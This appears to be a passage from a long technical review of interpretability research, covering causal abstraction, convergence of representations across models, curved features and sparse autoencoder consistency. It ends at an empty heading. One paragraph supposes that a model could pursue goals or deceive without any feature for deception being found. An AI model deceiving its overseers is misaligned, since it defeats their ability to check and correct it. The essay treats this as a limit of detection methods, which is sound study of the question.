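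Re-encodings that mix blocks, however, can prevent a researcher from controlling a concept by setting one block to a fixed value. In the earlier example, a layer stored how French a text was and how formal it was as (*f*, *g*), and the re-encoded version stored (*f* + *g*, *g*). In the first version, a researcher can make any text neutral between French and English by setting the first number to 0. In the second, they have to set it to *g*, which varies from text to text, and they need both numbers to read off the language. Zaghw and colleagues show the same problem with an XOR example.

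Mixing blocks doesn't always break an explanation. Suppose a concept depends only on whether two binary digits differ. If a re-encoding flips both digits whenever some third digit is 1, it mixes blocks, but the two digits still differ in the same cases. By the theorem, every re-encoding outside the permitted class breaks at least one possible explanation, but not necessarily all of them.

If two SAEs trained with different seeds describe the same concept with different sets of latents, and both sets span the same block, intervening on the whole set can have the same effect in both SAEs. But the region that Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable latents share across seeds is so large that it surely covers many concepts, and the differences between seeds could easily mix those concepts.

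Zaghw and colleagues also tested the idea on small autoencoders trained separately on artificial data. When they translated interventions from one autoencoder into another, the effects stayed approximately the same. Both the theorem and the experiment assume that the researcher knows which block belongs to which concept. A researcher can use them to carry a correct explanation over to another encoding, but not to tell whether the explanation was correct. If the alignment map can be any invertible function, Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies that the researcher can find suitable blocks for the wrong algorithm too.

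### Choosing the maps to suit the explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept Sutter and colleagues' theorem but dispute what follows from it. They compare it to an old point made by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle: if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, it is trivial to say that an object carries out a computation. Later philosophers hoped to avoid this by also requiring the object's causes and effects to match those of the computation. The theorem shows that even this requirement isn't enough if the mapping is unrestricted.

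Geiger, Harding and Icard use a circuit for hierarchical equality to illustrate the problem. The circuit computes *p*, whether the first pair is equal, and computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. It has no component for *q*, whether the second pair is equal. But the final answer is true exactly when *p* and *q* agree, so we can recover *q* by checking whether *p* agrees with the final answer. We can therefore translate (*p*, answer) into (*p*, *q*) and back. Under this translation, the circuit implements the algorithm that computes both *p* and *q*.

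The interventions also work, but they are strange. To set *p* to false and leave *q* alone, one has to change the component that stores *p* and also rewrite the rule for the final answer so that it depends only on the second pair. Many people would say that this circuit doesn't really use the algorithm.

Geiger, Harding and Icard say that it does, but that this may be a bad explanation of what the circuit does. They think we can hardly ask for more than an algorithm whose interventions all have the predicted effects if we only want to control one fixed behaviour of one fixed system. But researchers nearly always also want to know how the system will behave on inputs they haven't tried, or after further training. An explanation that relies on a contrived translation is unlikely to help with that.

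Suppose a child solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying the child computes *p* and *q*. We would expect the child to succeed with arrows too, as long as they can tell "up" from "down". If they fail, we would conclude that they hadn't learned a general notion of sameness. In the same way, an algorithm is a good explanation of a network if new inputs end up in the right place in the network's own encoding, so that the rest of the computation works as before.

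Later layers can easily read information that is encoded linearly, which gives researchers a reason to prefer linear maps in some cases. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict whether a language model would correctly answer unfamiliar versions of a question. In one case, the model had to say whether a price lay between two numbers, and the unfamiliar versions gave the price in a different currency.

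Their proposal improves on simply declaring that maps must be linear, because a prediction about new inputs can turn out to be wrong. It also explains why the test with unfamiliar names was so informative. But it doesn't give researchers a class of maps they can rely on before they have made such predictions. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the right class to vary between tasks and between brains and artificial networks. They think narrowing it down will require a better understanding of how networks learn and which encodings this learning tends to produce.

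## How trained networks encode concepts in practice

A network could in theory encode the same concept in endless ways, but training may reach only a few of them. If so, researchers could defend their assumptions about features with evidence from trained networks. In their survey, Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, where separately trained networks learn the same algorithms but may encode them differently, from strong universality, where the encodings converge too. They find good support for the weak version, since similar attention patterns, features and circuits recur across many models, but consider the evidence for the strong version fragile. Results from methods that look for one particular direction or latent will carry over to other networks only if something close to the strong version holds.

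### Why training might favour regular encodings

Nearly everything that reads an activation starts by multiplying it by a matrix. A neuron in the next MLP computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, and an attention head computes its queries, keys and values the same way. If the network encodes French as a direction, this multiplication is enough for every later component to read it, whereas if the encoding is curved, some component must first use neurons to undo the curve. This is a good reason to expect linear encodings for concepts that many later components use, but a weaker one for concepts that only one head uses.

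Many researchers also think that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in small steps, tends to find simple solutions rather than complicated ones that fit the training data equally well. The contrived encodings in the impossibility theorems would then be possible but very unlikely. This idea is hard to turn into a firm prediction, though, because what counts as simple depends on the architecture and the task.

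Limited capacity can also give a network a reason to use non-linear readouts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses a network that has to store two concepts, *a* and *b*, in a single number. If both are rare and never negative, the network can store *h* = *a* − *b*. Since the two concepts hardly ever occur together, ReLU(*h*) recovers *a* and ReLU(−*h*) recovers *b*, with an error that shrinks as the concepts get rarer. A linear readout of *h* can explain at most half of the variance in either concept.

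The same gap appears in larger spaces. Shi and colleagues report that for a single linear readout to work for every combination of active features, the number of dimensions must grow almost with the square of the number of features active at once. A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation can work with a number of dimensions roughly proportional to the number of active features. But *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that even if a network both writes and reads its features linearly, the total number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. A network therefore needn't give up linear encodings for lack of space, provided that few features are active together.

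The last proposed cause is shared data. Monday and Tuesday occur in much the same contexts in almost any large collection of text, so training can push separate networks to place them close together. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) shows how directly such statistics can shape activations. Researchers assign arbitrary words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid, and the model reads the words that a random walk on the grid passes through. Once the model has read enough of them, its activations for the words form a grid. The words' ordinary meanings can't explain this, because the assignment is arbitrary. The grid is bent, roughly like half a sphere, because a random walk visits the inner squares more often than the outer ones.

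This rearrangement fits the idea that similar data lead to similar encodings, though it isn't direct evidence about training because it happens while the model reads one prompt. It also suggests that the encodings depend on conditions that developers can change. Training pressure can also change how a network encodes a concept.

### Comparing separately trained models

The best-known claim of this kind is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024. It holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one model learns from images and another from text. In the standard test, vision models process 1,024 images and language models process the matching captions. If two images are close together in a vision model's activations, their captions should also be close in a language model's. Huh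 and colleagues found that this agreement increased with the models' capability.

Mutual nearest neighbours, a common measure of agreement, is the share of each image's ten closest neighbours that match the ten closest neighbours of its caption. Two unrelated models would score about 1%, because the ten neighbours are drawn from 1,023 candidates. Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), measures how well the similarities between all pairs of inputs in one model agree with those in the other.

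In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that large models can score higher on some of these measures just because they are large. If activations have more dimensions than there are inputs, even unrelated models get a CKA score well above zero. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to get a high score by luck.

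To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions and repeated the whole search many times. This gave them a threshold that unrelated data would rarely exceed. They then rescaled the scores so that the threshold counts as 0 and perfect agreement as 1. For example, a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairings of a language model with a vision model. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on the overall geometry, and renamed the hypothesis "Aristotelian".

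*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) used the same 204 pairings but interpreted the contrast differently. Unlike the nearest-neighbour measure, CKA looks at all the inputs at once and depends on numerical similarities. To separate these two differences, the paper linked all the inputs in each model into a tree with the smallest possible total length, then counted the links that both trees share. This measure covers all the inputs but ignores the lengths of the links. It also rose with capability and ranked the model pairs almost exactly as mutual nearest neighbours did (a rank correlation of 0.97).

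I'd expect some of that correlation for purely mathematical reasons.

The tree always includes the link between each input and its nearest neighbour. These links make up at least half of the tree, so it is a less global measure than it sounds.

The results on distances are more informative. You et al. rescored the neighbours and links that two models shared, giving less credit the more the models disagreed about the distances. A 10% mismatch reduces the credit by about 9% on a lenient setting and by about 60% on a stricter one, where the scores fell to between 35% and 39% of their original level. Stricter tests always give lower scores, but the scores also rose less with capability when the distances had to agree more closely. So more capable models agree better about which inputs belong together, but there is much less evidence that they agree about how far apart those inputs are.

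Even agreement about neighbours depends on the test. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that it drops as the set of inputs grows. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbours of a dog might be other animals, but among millions they would be very similar dogs, so matching them requires much finer agreement. Vision and language models agree on broad categories almost as well as two models of the same kind do, but less well on the fine ordering within a category. Scores also fall when each image has several captions, but the paper attributes this to the test's assumption that each image has exactly one match. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) adds that language models differ in how consistently they represent different captions of the same scene, and that correcting for this changes which models look most aligned.

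Images and text are a hard case for convergence, and two language models trained on similar text may well have more in common. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) studies networks that learn by predicting the representation of one view of an example from another view. It proves that if two kinds of data show the same world, and the paired views relate the same states of that world, separately trained networks learn the same representation up to a rotation. In its experiments, a text model trained this way, with 109 million parameters, aligned with vision better than ordinary language models 660 times its size. So increasing scale isn't the only way to produce convergence, and training models to predict the next word seems to be an inefficient way to do it.

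### What a high similarity score can hide

Each measure ignores some differences between encodings. The table includes canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method that finds linear combinations of neurons in one model that vary together with linear combinations of neurons in another.

| Measure | What it compares | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | Quantities that one can read linearly from both models | Angles, lengths and the choice of axes |
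| CKA | Similarities between all pairs of inputs | Rotations and overall scale |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which inputs are closest to each input | Distances and the choice of axes |
| Shared tree links | Which inputs the shortest tree connects | Distances and the choice of axes |
| Neuron correlation | Whether two neurons respond to the same inputs | Features spread over many neurons |

None of these measures identifies features. Two models may have the same nearest neighbours but different features. For example, one model might have separate features for language and topic, and the other a merged feature for each combination, such as French law or French sport, yet both may place French legal texts next to one another. Two models that share a feature for French may also have very different nearest neighbours if one gives that feature ten times the weight.

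Even a perfect score would not settle which features to choose. Two identical copies of a network match on every measure in the table, but Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same activations with different random seeds can share less than half of their latents.

To match SAE features across models, researchers typically pair latents that fire on the same tokens, then check whether the paired latents are arranged similarly in both dictionaries. A good match is evidence that the models have something in common, but a missing match is harder to interpret because a second SAE trained on the same model might also lack that latent.

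Comparing neurons avoids this problem, since they are part of the network itself. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) found that between 1% and 5% of neurons are universal, meaning they respond to the same inputs in models that differ only in their random seed. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training. Universal neurons appeared early and became more common, especially in deeper layers, and over 80% of them remained universal at later stages. Ablating them made the models' predictions significantly worse.

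Different training runs reproduce some encodings down to the individual neuron, and the networks rely on them. But only a small minority of neurons match in this way. The others may still encode shared features in combination, which comparing neurons one at a time can't detect.

At a much coarser level, the regularity is more striking. *Embryology of a Language Model*

A 2025 paper mapped how the components of four small models, trained from different seeds, respond to different kinds of token. The four maps had much the same overall shape, including a distinct group for spaces, but the paper does not explain the smaller differences between them.

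### Circles and other curves

The best-known exceptions to the idea of one direction per concept are circles. Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year in order around a circle. Wurgaft and colleagues studied these circles by asking Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages.

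The argument that linear readouts take little computation may help to explain why a network would arrange the days of the week in a circle. If the days lay along a line, a linear readout could only rise or fall from one end to the other, so it could never be highest for Wednesday. On a circle, a readout in Wednesday's direction gives 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and less for the other days.

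The model's outputs have the same circular structure. When it answers "Friday", most of the remaining probability goes to Thursday and Saturday. Wurgaft and colleagues measured the distances between answers along the curve of activations and along a similar curve of output probabilities. For weekdays, the two sets of distances had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.89 when they measured activation distances in a straight line. For people's ages, which lie on an open curve, the correlation was 0.999 along the curve and 0.36 in a straight line.

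They also tested whether the curve matters for behaviour. Moving the activation along the curve from one day to another shifted the model's answer through the days in between. Moving it in a straight line took it through the inside of the loop, where activations don't normally occur, and the answer jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Across four tasks, the straight path took the outputs about 2.8 times as far from the model's normal range as the curved path did. *The Shape of Beliefs* similarly found that steering along the curve kept a model's numerical predictions much closer to the intended distribution than steering in a straight line.

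This is good evidence that the curves have a causal role. However, fitting such a curve requires knowing beforehand that the concept has an order and where each input falls in it. It's much less clear how to find the curve for a concept like deception.

A curve can also be hard to notice. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model must track how many characters the current line already contains. A linear probe for this count explained 98.5% of the variance. On that evidence alone, a researcher would probably conclude that the model stores the count along a single direction rather than a curve.

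The average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. Replacing the activation within only those six dimensions changed where the model broke the line. Gurnee and colleagues explain the shape as a compromise between giving each count its own dimension, which would take up too much space, and using a single direction, which wouldn't keep the counts distinct enough. Attention heads then compare the count with the line width by rotating the curve for one until it lines up with the curve for the other.

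Ten features from a sparse dictionary cover the same curve, each responding to a range of character counts, such as 35 to 55. Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the curve as two valid descriptions, though the curve is simpler. They found similar features in dictionaries of different sizes, so dividing the curve into features gave fairly consistent results, at least in this case.

### Features that no flat subspace contains

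The circle and the representation of the character count are curved, but each lies in a small flat subspace. A method that searches over rotations can find that subspace, and a researcher can overwrite the activation inside it without changing the rest of the activation. Geiger, Harding and Icard call features like the circle multi-dimensional but linear.

Csordás and colleagues found a different kind of code, the "onion" code, in small recurrent networks, an older type of network that reads its input one step at a time. The networks had to memorise a sequence of symbols and repeat it. They stored each symbol as the direction of a vector and its position in the sequence as the vector's order of magnitude. For example, a network might multiply the first symbol's vector by 1, the second's by 0.1 and the third's by 0.01, then add the results. The sequence A, B, A would be stored as 1.01 times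 the vector for A plus 0.1 times the vector for B.

The network encodes the first and third symbols along the same line, so no direction or plane represents the third position alone. To read the third symbol, the network must first compute the larger contributions and remove them. A search limited to rotations would miss how each position is encoded, because a rotation can't separate the positions.

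These were small networks trained on one artificial task. In August 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote that nobody knew of a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model. Kim (2026), in *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models*, has since reported a non-linear feature with a causal effect in two such models, where a linear map trained the same way had almost no effect. This may be the first real counterexample, but flexible maps can also succeed on random networks, so the result would be more convincing with random-network controls.

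### Fractured representations

An encoding can also be disorganised without being curved. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley, 2025) compares small networks that each draw a single picture. Such a network takes the coordinates of a point and outputs its colour, so each neuron's contribution can be displayed as an image. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors guided an evolutionary search by choosing pictures they liked. The researchers trained the others by gradient descent to draw the same pictures.

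The evolved and trained networks produced nearly identical outputs, but their internal representations were very different. In the evolved network for a picture of a skull, changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye. Similar changes in the trained network distorted the picture in ways that had no clear meaning. Kumar and colleagues call what they found in the trained network a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as the skull's symmetry, in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because aspects of the picture that should be independent affect one another.

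This is some evidence against the view that gradient descent reliably finds simple solutions. But reusable representations of mouths or symmetry don't help a network that only has to draw one picture, whereas a language model has to use the same concepts in millions of different texts. Kumar and colleagues suggest that large models may have fractured representations too, but experiments on networks that each draw one picture can't show how common such representations are in large models.

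### Concepts that may have no encoding

All of this assumes that any concept a network uses is written somewhere in its activations. Lewis Smith challenges that assumption as part of his argument against the strong feature hypothesis. The hypothesis combines the strong linear view with the idea that each direction has one meaning a person can understand. If it were true, a long enough list of features would completely describe the model, and we could check the model's safety by going through the list.

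Smith doubts that the world divides neatly into simple concepts. "Dog" could be a basic concept or a combination of breeds, and a larger dictionary can always split it further. Some useful variables may not correspond to anything in the input. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but someone who looked only at which texts activate the counter would struggle to work out what it does.

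Drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Smith argues more radically that a system can behave as if it follows a rule without storing the rule anywhere. A chess program may always move its knights correctly because of many small heuristics, none of which states how knights move. If it prefers one move to another after a long search through possible continuations, it may not record the reason in any single place. A bacterium acts as if its goal were to reproduce, but it presumably doesn't represent that goal. A model might also pursue a goal without representing it, in which case no list of the model's features would include that goal.

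These arguments concern what is possible and don't show how often it happens in language models. Smith accepts that many concepts have linear encodings and works on finding them. Finding an explicit feature for deception would still be useful evidence about a model, but failing to find one wouldn't show that the model can't deceive, even if every network encoded its features in the same way.

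## Adding assumptions to the feature-finding method

Sparsity often leaves several dictionaries that describe a layer's activations about equally well, so sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained with different seeds learn different features. Researchers have tried to narrow the choice by building further assumptions into the SAE while leaving the network unchanged. Some of these assumptions make separate runs learn much more similar features, but it is harder to tell whether the network uses those features.

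### The same dictionary can give different codes

Most work on consistency compares dictionaries. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, also compare the sparse codes, which researchers rely on when they report that a feature is active in a text. They prove that two SAEs can have the same dictionary, reconstruct every activation equally well, and still activate different latents.

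The proof puts four dictionary vectors in one plane, for example (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). One SAE's encoder can represent the activation (1, 1) using the first two vectors, each with a strength of 1. Another SAE's encoder can use the last two, each with a strength of about 0.75. Both codes have two active latents and reconstruct the activation exactly. If the first two latents stood for "French" and "formal", the first SAE would detect both concepts and the second would detect neither.

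The theorem shows only that such dictionaries exist, which mathematicians who study sparse codes have long known. Their existence matters because high similarity between dictionaries is the usual evidence that an SAE is consistent.

### Restricted isometry

The spark condition would exclude this dictionary, but not one that only just meets the condition, whose codes can be almost as ambiguous. The restricted isometry property is a stricter condition that measures how close a dictionary comes to failing. It requires that

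(1 − δ)|*z*|² ≤ |*Dz*|² ≤ (1 + δ)|*z*|²

for every code *z* with no more than a given number of active latents. In words, a reconstruction must have nearly the same length as its code. If δ is 0, vectors that are active together are at right angles, and larger values allow more overlap.

This condition limits how much two codes for the same activation can differ. Suppose *z* and *z*′ both reconstruct the activation with an error of at most ε. Their reconstructions are then at most 2ε apart, so |*D*(*z* − *z*′)| ≤ 2ε. If the condition covers the difference *z* − *z*′, then |*z* − *z*′| ≤ 2ε/√(1 − δ). With an error of 0.1 and δ = 0.5, the codes can differ by at most about 0.28. The dictionary with four vectors in a plane fails the condition for every δ below 1, because its two codes for (1, 1) differ by a nonzero code whose reconstruction is zero.

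Nobody can check this condition in full for a real SAE. With 4,096 latents and 40 active at a time, there are more than 10⁹⁶ combinations to test. Nelson and colleagues therefore use a weaker condition, the approximate restricted isometry property, which covers only combinations that come up in the data. They take the codes of two randomly chosen activations, collect the latents that are active in either, and require the inequality to hold for every code that uses only those latents. This is much easier to measure, but it doesn't cover activations unlike those in the training data.

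The main theorem concerns two SAEs that both have this property and reconstruct every activation with an error of at most ε. If the latents also occur in varied enough combinations and strengths, the two SAEs' dictionaries and codes match up to order and sign, with remaining differences at most proportional to ε.

The proof treats the latents in one code as spanning a flat patch of activation space. Both SAEs reconstruct the same activations, so each patch from one SAE must nearly coincide with a patch from the other. Suppose "French" occurs with "formal" in some texts and with "sport" in others. The patches for these two pairs share only the line along the "French" vector, so the second SAE must also have a vector close to that line. After the paper was accepted, the researchers checked the proof in the proof language Lean with help from GPT-6 Astra. They found that their assumption about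 varied strengths was too weak and strengthened it.

With 40 active latents, the theorem's conditions can hold only if every error is below 1% of the length of the longest activation. The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on the language model Pythia-160M had typical errors of around 40%. For these SAEs, the theorem is only a guide to what might improve consistency, and experiments would have to test whether it does.

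### Three changes to the SAE

The theory led to three changes to the standard TopK SAE. The first allows negative strengths. A TopK SAE can only add its vectors, so it may use two latents for a pair of opposites, such as formal and informal. The new version, AbsTopK, keeps the *k* strengths that are largest in absolute value.

The second change adds a penalty to the loss for overlap between latents that are likely to be active together. Before the SAE discards any latents, the 2*k* with the largest values are selected. For each one, the penalty adds up the squared cosine similarities between its vector and those of the other selected latents, then averages these totals. The average is zero when all the vectors are at right angles to each other.

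The third change is a better encoder. It computes the code in five steps rather than the usual single step, using a learned matrix to correct the code at each step.

Nelson and colleagues trained several SAEs of each kind with different seeds and paired their latents. They measured code overlap by dividing the number of latents active in both codes by the number active in either. Every code has 40 active latents, so two codes that share 23 have an overlap of 23/57, or about 0.40. Dictionary similarity is the average cosine similarity of paired latents, ignoring sign. The table adds the changes one at a time.

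| Version | Code overlap, artificial data | Code overlap, Pythia-160M | Dictionary similarity, Pythia-160M | Squared error, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.813 | 0.166 |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.873 | 0.177 |
| Overlap penalty added | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.858 | 0.179 |
| Five-step encoder added | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.797 | 0.148 |

The full version is almost perfectly consistent on artificial data, but it does slightly worse than the ordinary TopK SAE on Pythia-160M. The simplest version does best there, with two runs sharing about 31 of their 40 active latents instead of 23.

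The artificial data suited the new design well. Each activation was an exact sum of 40 features, and the SAE had exactly as many latents as there were features, so a perfect solution existed. The features' true strengths were negative half the time, which a TopK SAE with one latent per feature cannot represent. Part of the jump from 0.113 to 0.487 therefore comes from how the researchers generated the data. The full version also did well on a harder artificial set with clustered features (0.873 against 0.149), but it again did worse than TopK on activations from the image model DINOv2 (0.356 against 0.519).

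Nelson and colleagues think the remaining problem is mostly optimisation. The full version has the lowest error on Pythia-160M, so its encoder is powerful enough, but training reaches a different solution each time. Another experiment suggests that the artificial and real data differ in a more basic way. The researchers kept the dictionaries from the AbsTopK version and used a slower search to find a code for each activation. This raised the overlap from 0.487 to 0.914 on the artificial data but lowered it from 0.631 to 0.398 on Pythia-160M. Real activations may not be exact sparse sums, in which case the slower search could fit the remainder differently in each run.

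Greater consistency also didn't make the SAEs more useful in standard tests. When using latents to detect known concepts in Pythia-160M, all four versions scored between 0.906 and 0.909. The ordinary TopK SAE was best at removing a misleading concept from a classifier.

### Building the dictionary from real activations

An ordinary SAE's dictionary vectors can point in any direction, even one unrelated to any activation. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) requires every vector to be a weighted average of real activations, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Training adjusts these weights instead of the vectors themselves, so the constraint doesn't need an extra term in the loss.

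Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations would be impractical, so they first grouped the activations into 32,000 clusters and used the clusters' centres. A relaxed version also adds a small correction of limited length to each vector. On DINOv2, with 2,000 latents, this raised the average similarity between seeds from 0.54 for a TopK SAE to 0.93. The share of variance explained hardly changed (89.5% and 89.3%). An older method, convex non-negative matrix factorisation, was just as stable but explained only 55% of the variance.

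This is a large gain, but it may be less impressive than it looks. The vectors in the relaxed version are concentrated around far fewer directions than those of the TopK SAE, which makes it easier to find a similar partner for each one. The most similar pair of vectors within a dictionary had a cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.73 for the TopK SAE. Restricted isometry requires the opposite, since an encoder can easily swap one near-parallel vector for another. Fel and colleagues compared dictionaries, not codes, so the codes may have been much less stable. In their published pseudocode, each latent also starts as one of the cluster centres. If the runs used the same centres, they began with the same dictionary.

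Fel and colleagues also ran a test with known answers. They made collages of four objects, such as different gems, passed them through an image model, and trained SAEs with one latent per kind of object. They checked how accurately the best latent for each kind of object indicated whether that object was in the picture. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE was right 94% of the time and the TopK SAE 81%. Always answering "absent" would be right between 56% and 80% of the time, depending on the number of kinds, so the TopK SAE had learned little. This result is better evidence for the archetypal method than its stability is, though all the experiments used image models.

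### Putting the latents in order

Another assumption is that some features matter more than others and should come first. Wang and colleagues train an SAE to reconstruct each activation *h* from the first latent alone, the first two, the first three, and so on. The loss is a weighted sum of the errors |*h* − *ĥ*ₗ|², where *ĥ*ₗ is the reconstruction from the first *l* latents. Their ordered SAE extends the Matryoshka SAE, which does the same for a few group sizes.

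The idea has a precise justification in a simpler setting. An autoencoder with no sparsity and fewer latents than dimensions finds the flat subspace that best fits the data, but any set of axes for that subspace fits equally well. If the axes must be at right angles and the ordered loss applies, the only solution is the directions of greatest variance, ordered from largest to smallest.

Wang and colleagues state a similar theorem for sparse dictionaries, in which minimizing the loss under the spark condition recovers the true features in order of frequency. This can't be true for every choice of weights. Suppose every activation is one of two equally common features of length 1, with directions 30 degrees apart, and the SAE can use only one latent at a time. The correct dictionary has no error when both latents are available, but with the first latent alone it misses the second feature, for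 an average squared error of 0.5. With equal weights on the two cases, its loss is 0.25. If the SAE instead uses the first latent for both features, at a strength of 0.87 for the second, the average squared error is 0.125 in both cases, so the loss is also 0.125. The ordered loss can therefore favour merging two similar features into one latent.

This is less of a problem when features are almost at right angles, as they were in Wang and colleagues' toy experiment. The experiment used 100 random features in 80 dimensions, with five active at a time. The average similarity between learned and true features was 0.48 for an ordinary SAE and 0.81 for the ordered one.

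On Google's Gemma 2 2B, the order of latents was more consistent across the ordered SAEs than across the Matryoshka SAEs, but the ordered SAEs' dictionaries were less similar to each other overall. The gains were in the early latents, and the ordered SAEs fell behind one of the two Matryoshka versions somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 of the 4,096 latents. Rare features, including any that matter for safety, are likely to be among the later latents, where this method does worst.

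### Counting bits instead of latents

Sparsity penalises an SAE for each active latent, but not for how much information it takes to specify which latents are active. The minimum description length principle counts this information too. If you sent someone all the activations in a file, it would need to contain the dictionary and, for each activation, the active latents, their strengths and the remaining error. By this principle, the best dictionary gives the shortest file. *Interpretability as Compression*, by Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, applied this idea to SAEs.

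Minimising description length instead of the number of active latents can remove the incentive to merge latents. Suppose there are three colours and three shapes, all nine combinations are equally common, and the latents' strengths never vary. Specifying a colour takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and so does specifying a shape, for a total of 3.17 bits. Specifying one of nine merged latents takes log₂ 9, which is also 3.17 bits. Merging halves the number of active latents but makes the full description longer, because it saves no bits here and requires nine dictionary vectors instead of six.

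The result changes if most squares are blue. If the file encodes each latent independently, a "blue square" latent can then shorten it, even if the network handles colour and shape separately. Like sparsity, description length depends on which concepts occur together in the data, not on what the network does with them.

### When theory guarantees the true features

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ask when an SAE is certain to find the true features, assuming that activations are sums of directions. They study a simplified SAE that has no offsets or sparsity penalty and uses the same weights to encode and decode. They show that even the best such SAE usually fails to find the true features.

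In one of their examples, a network stores three features in two dimensions. The first has its own axis, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second axis. If the strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2), because the last two mostly cancel. The best SAE returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second feature, which was the strongest, now looks weaker than the first, and the third has disappeared. Strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would have produced exactly the same activation, so no method could recover the original strengths from that activation alone.

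Cui and colleagues prove that if features are so rare that two almost never occur together, the best SAE recovers them and is unique up to order. But the theorem also assumes that no two feature directions have a positive dot product. A space of *d* dimensions has room for at most 2*d* such directions, so a layer with 768 dimensions could have no more than 1,536 features. The superposition hypothesis allows far more. Language models also may not meet the rarity condition, since their SAEs usually have dozens of latents active at once. For less sparse features, Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight to errors on neurons that mix many features.

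These theorems describe the SAE with the lowest loss, which training may not find. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, analyse the training procedure itself. Their method makes each latent fire rarely, without stopping altogether, by adjusting its firing threshold during training instead of using a sparsity penalty. They prove that this recovers every feature if the activations come from their statistical model and meet certain conditions. A practical version, tested on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, learned more consistent features than the methods they compared it with.

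They assume in their model that strengths are never negative, reasoning that the opposite of a feature would often be a different or even contradictory concept. Yet allowing negative strengths was the most helpful change on Pythia-160M in Nelson and colleagues' experiments. A theorem that guarantees recovery under one of these assumptions is little help if the network satisfies the other.

### Each design finds concepts of a particular shape

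*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that every SAE design can isolate only concepts arranged in the way the design assumes, so the choice of SAE partly determines which concepts a researcher will find.

A latent in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE fires when a weighted sum of the activation's entries is high enough, so it fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary. It can fire on a single concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all the others. A TopK latent fires only when its weighted sum is among the largest in the SAE, which allows more flexible boundaries based on angle. But a TopK SAE uses the same number of latents for every activation, even though one concept may vary along a single direction and another along dozens.

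The researchers tested both limits on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. In the first test, which used two dimensions, they placed some clusters where no straight line could separate them from the rest. They scored latents by F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. The ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a cluster that a line could separate, but never above 0.5 on a cluster that no line could separate. In the second test, each of five clusters spanned between 6 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only if it had more active latents than the cluster had dimensions.

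Hindupur and colleagues then designed SpaDE, an SAE without these two limits. Each of its latents responds to how close an activation is to a learned point, and the number of active latents can vary. SpaDE scored 1 on both kinds of cluster. Its latents also matched parts of speech in a small transformer and classes of images in DINOv2 better than the other designs' latents did.

SpaDE also makes assumptions, as its designers point out. It assumes that concepts are separated by distance, and it can split one concept into several overly specific latents. They tested it only on mutually exclusive concepts, such as noun and verb. Text can be both French and formal, so it's unclear how well SpaDE would handle those concepts.

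*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) similarly distinguishes dictionaries of directions from dictionaries of points. The paper implies two quite different solutions for the circle of weekdays. A dictionary of directions needs vectors that together span the plane of the circle, while a dictionary of points needs landmarks around the circle. Either can reconstruct the days well, so a researcher can't use low reconstruction error to choose between them.

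### Why agreement between runs is not enough

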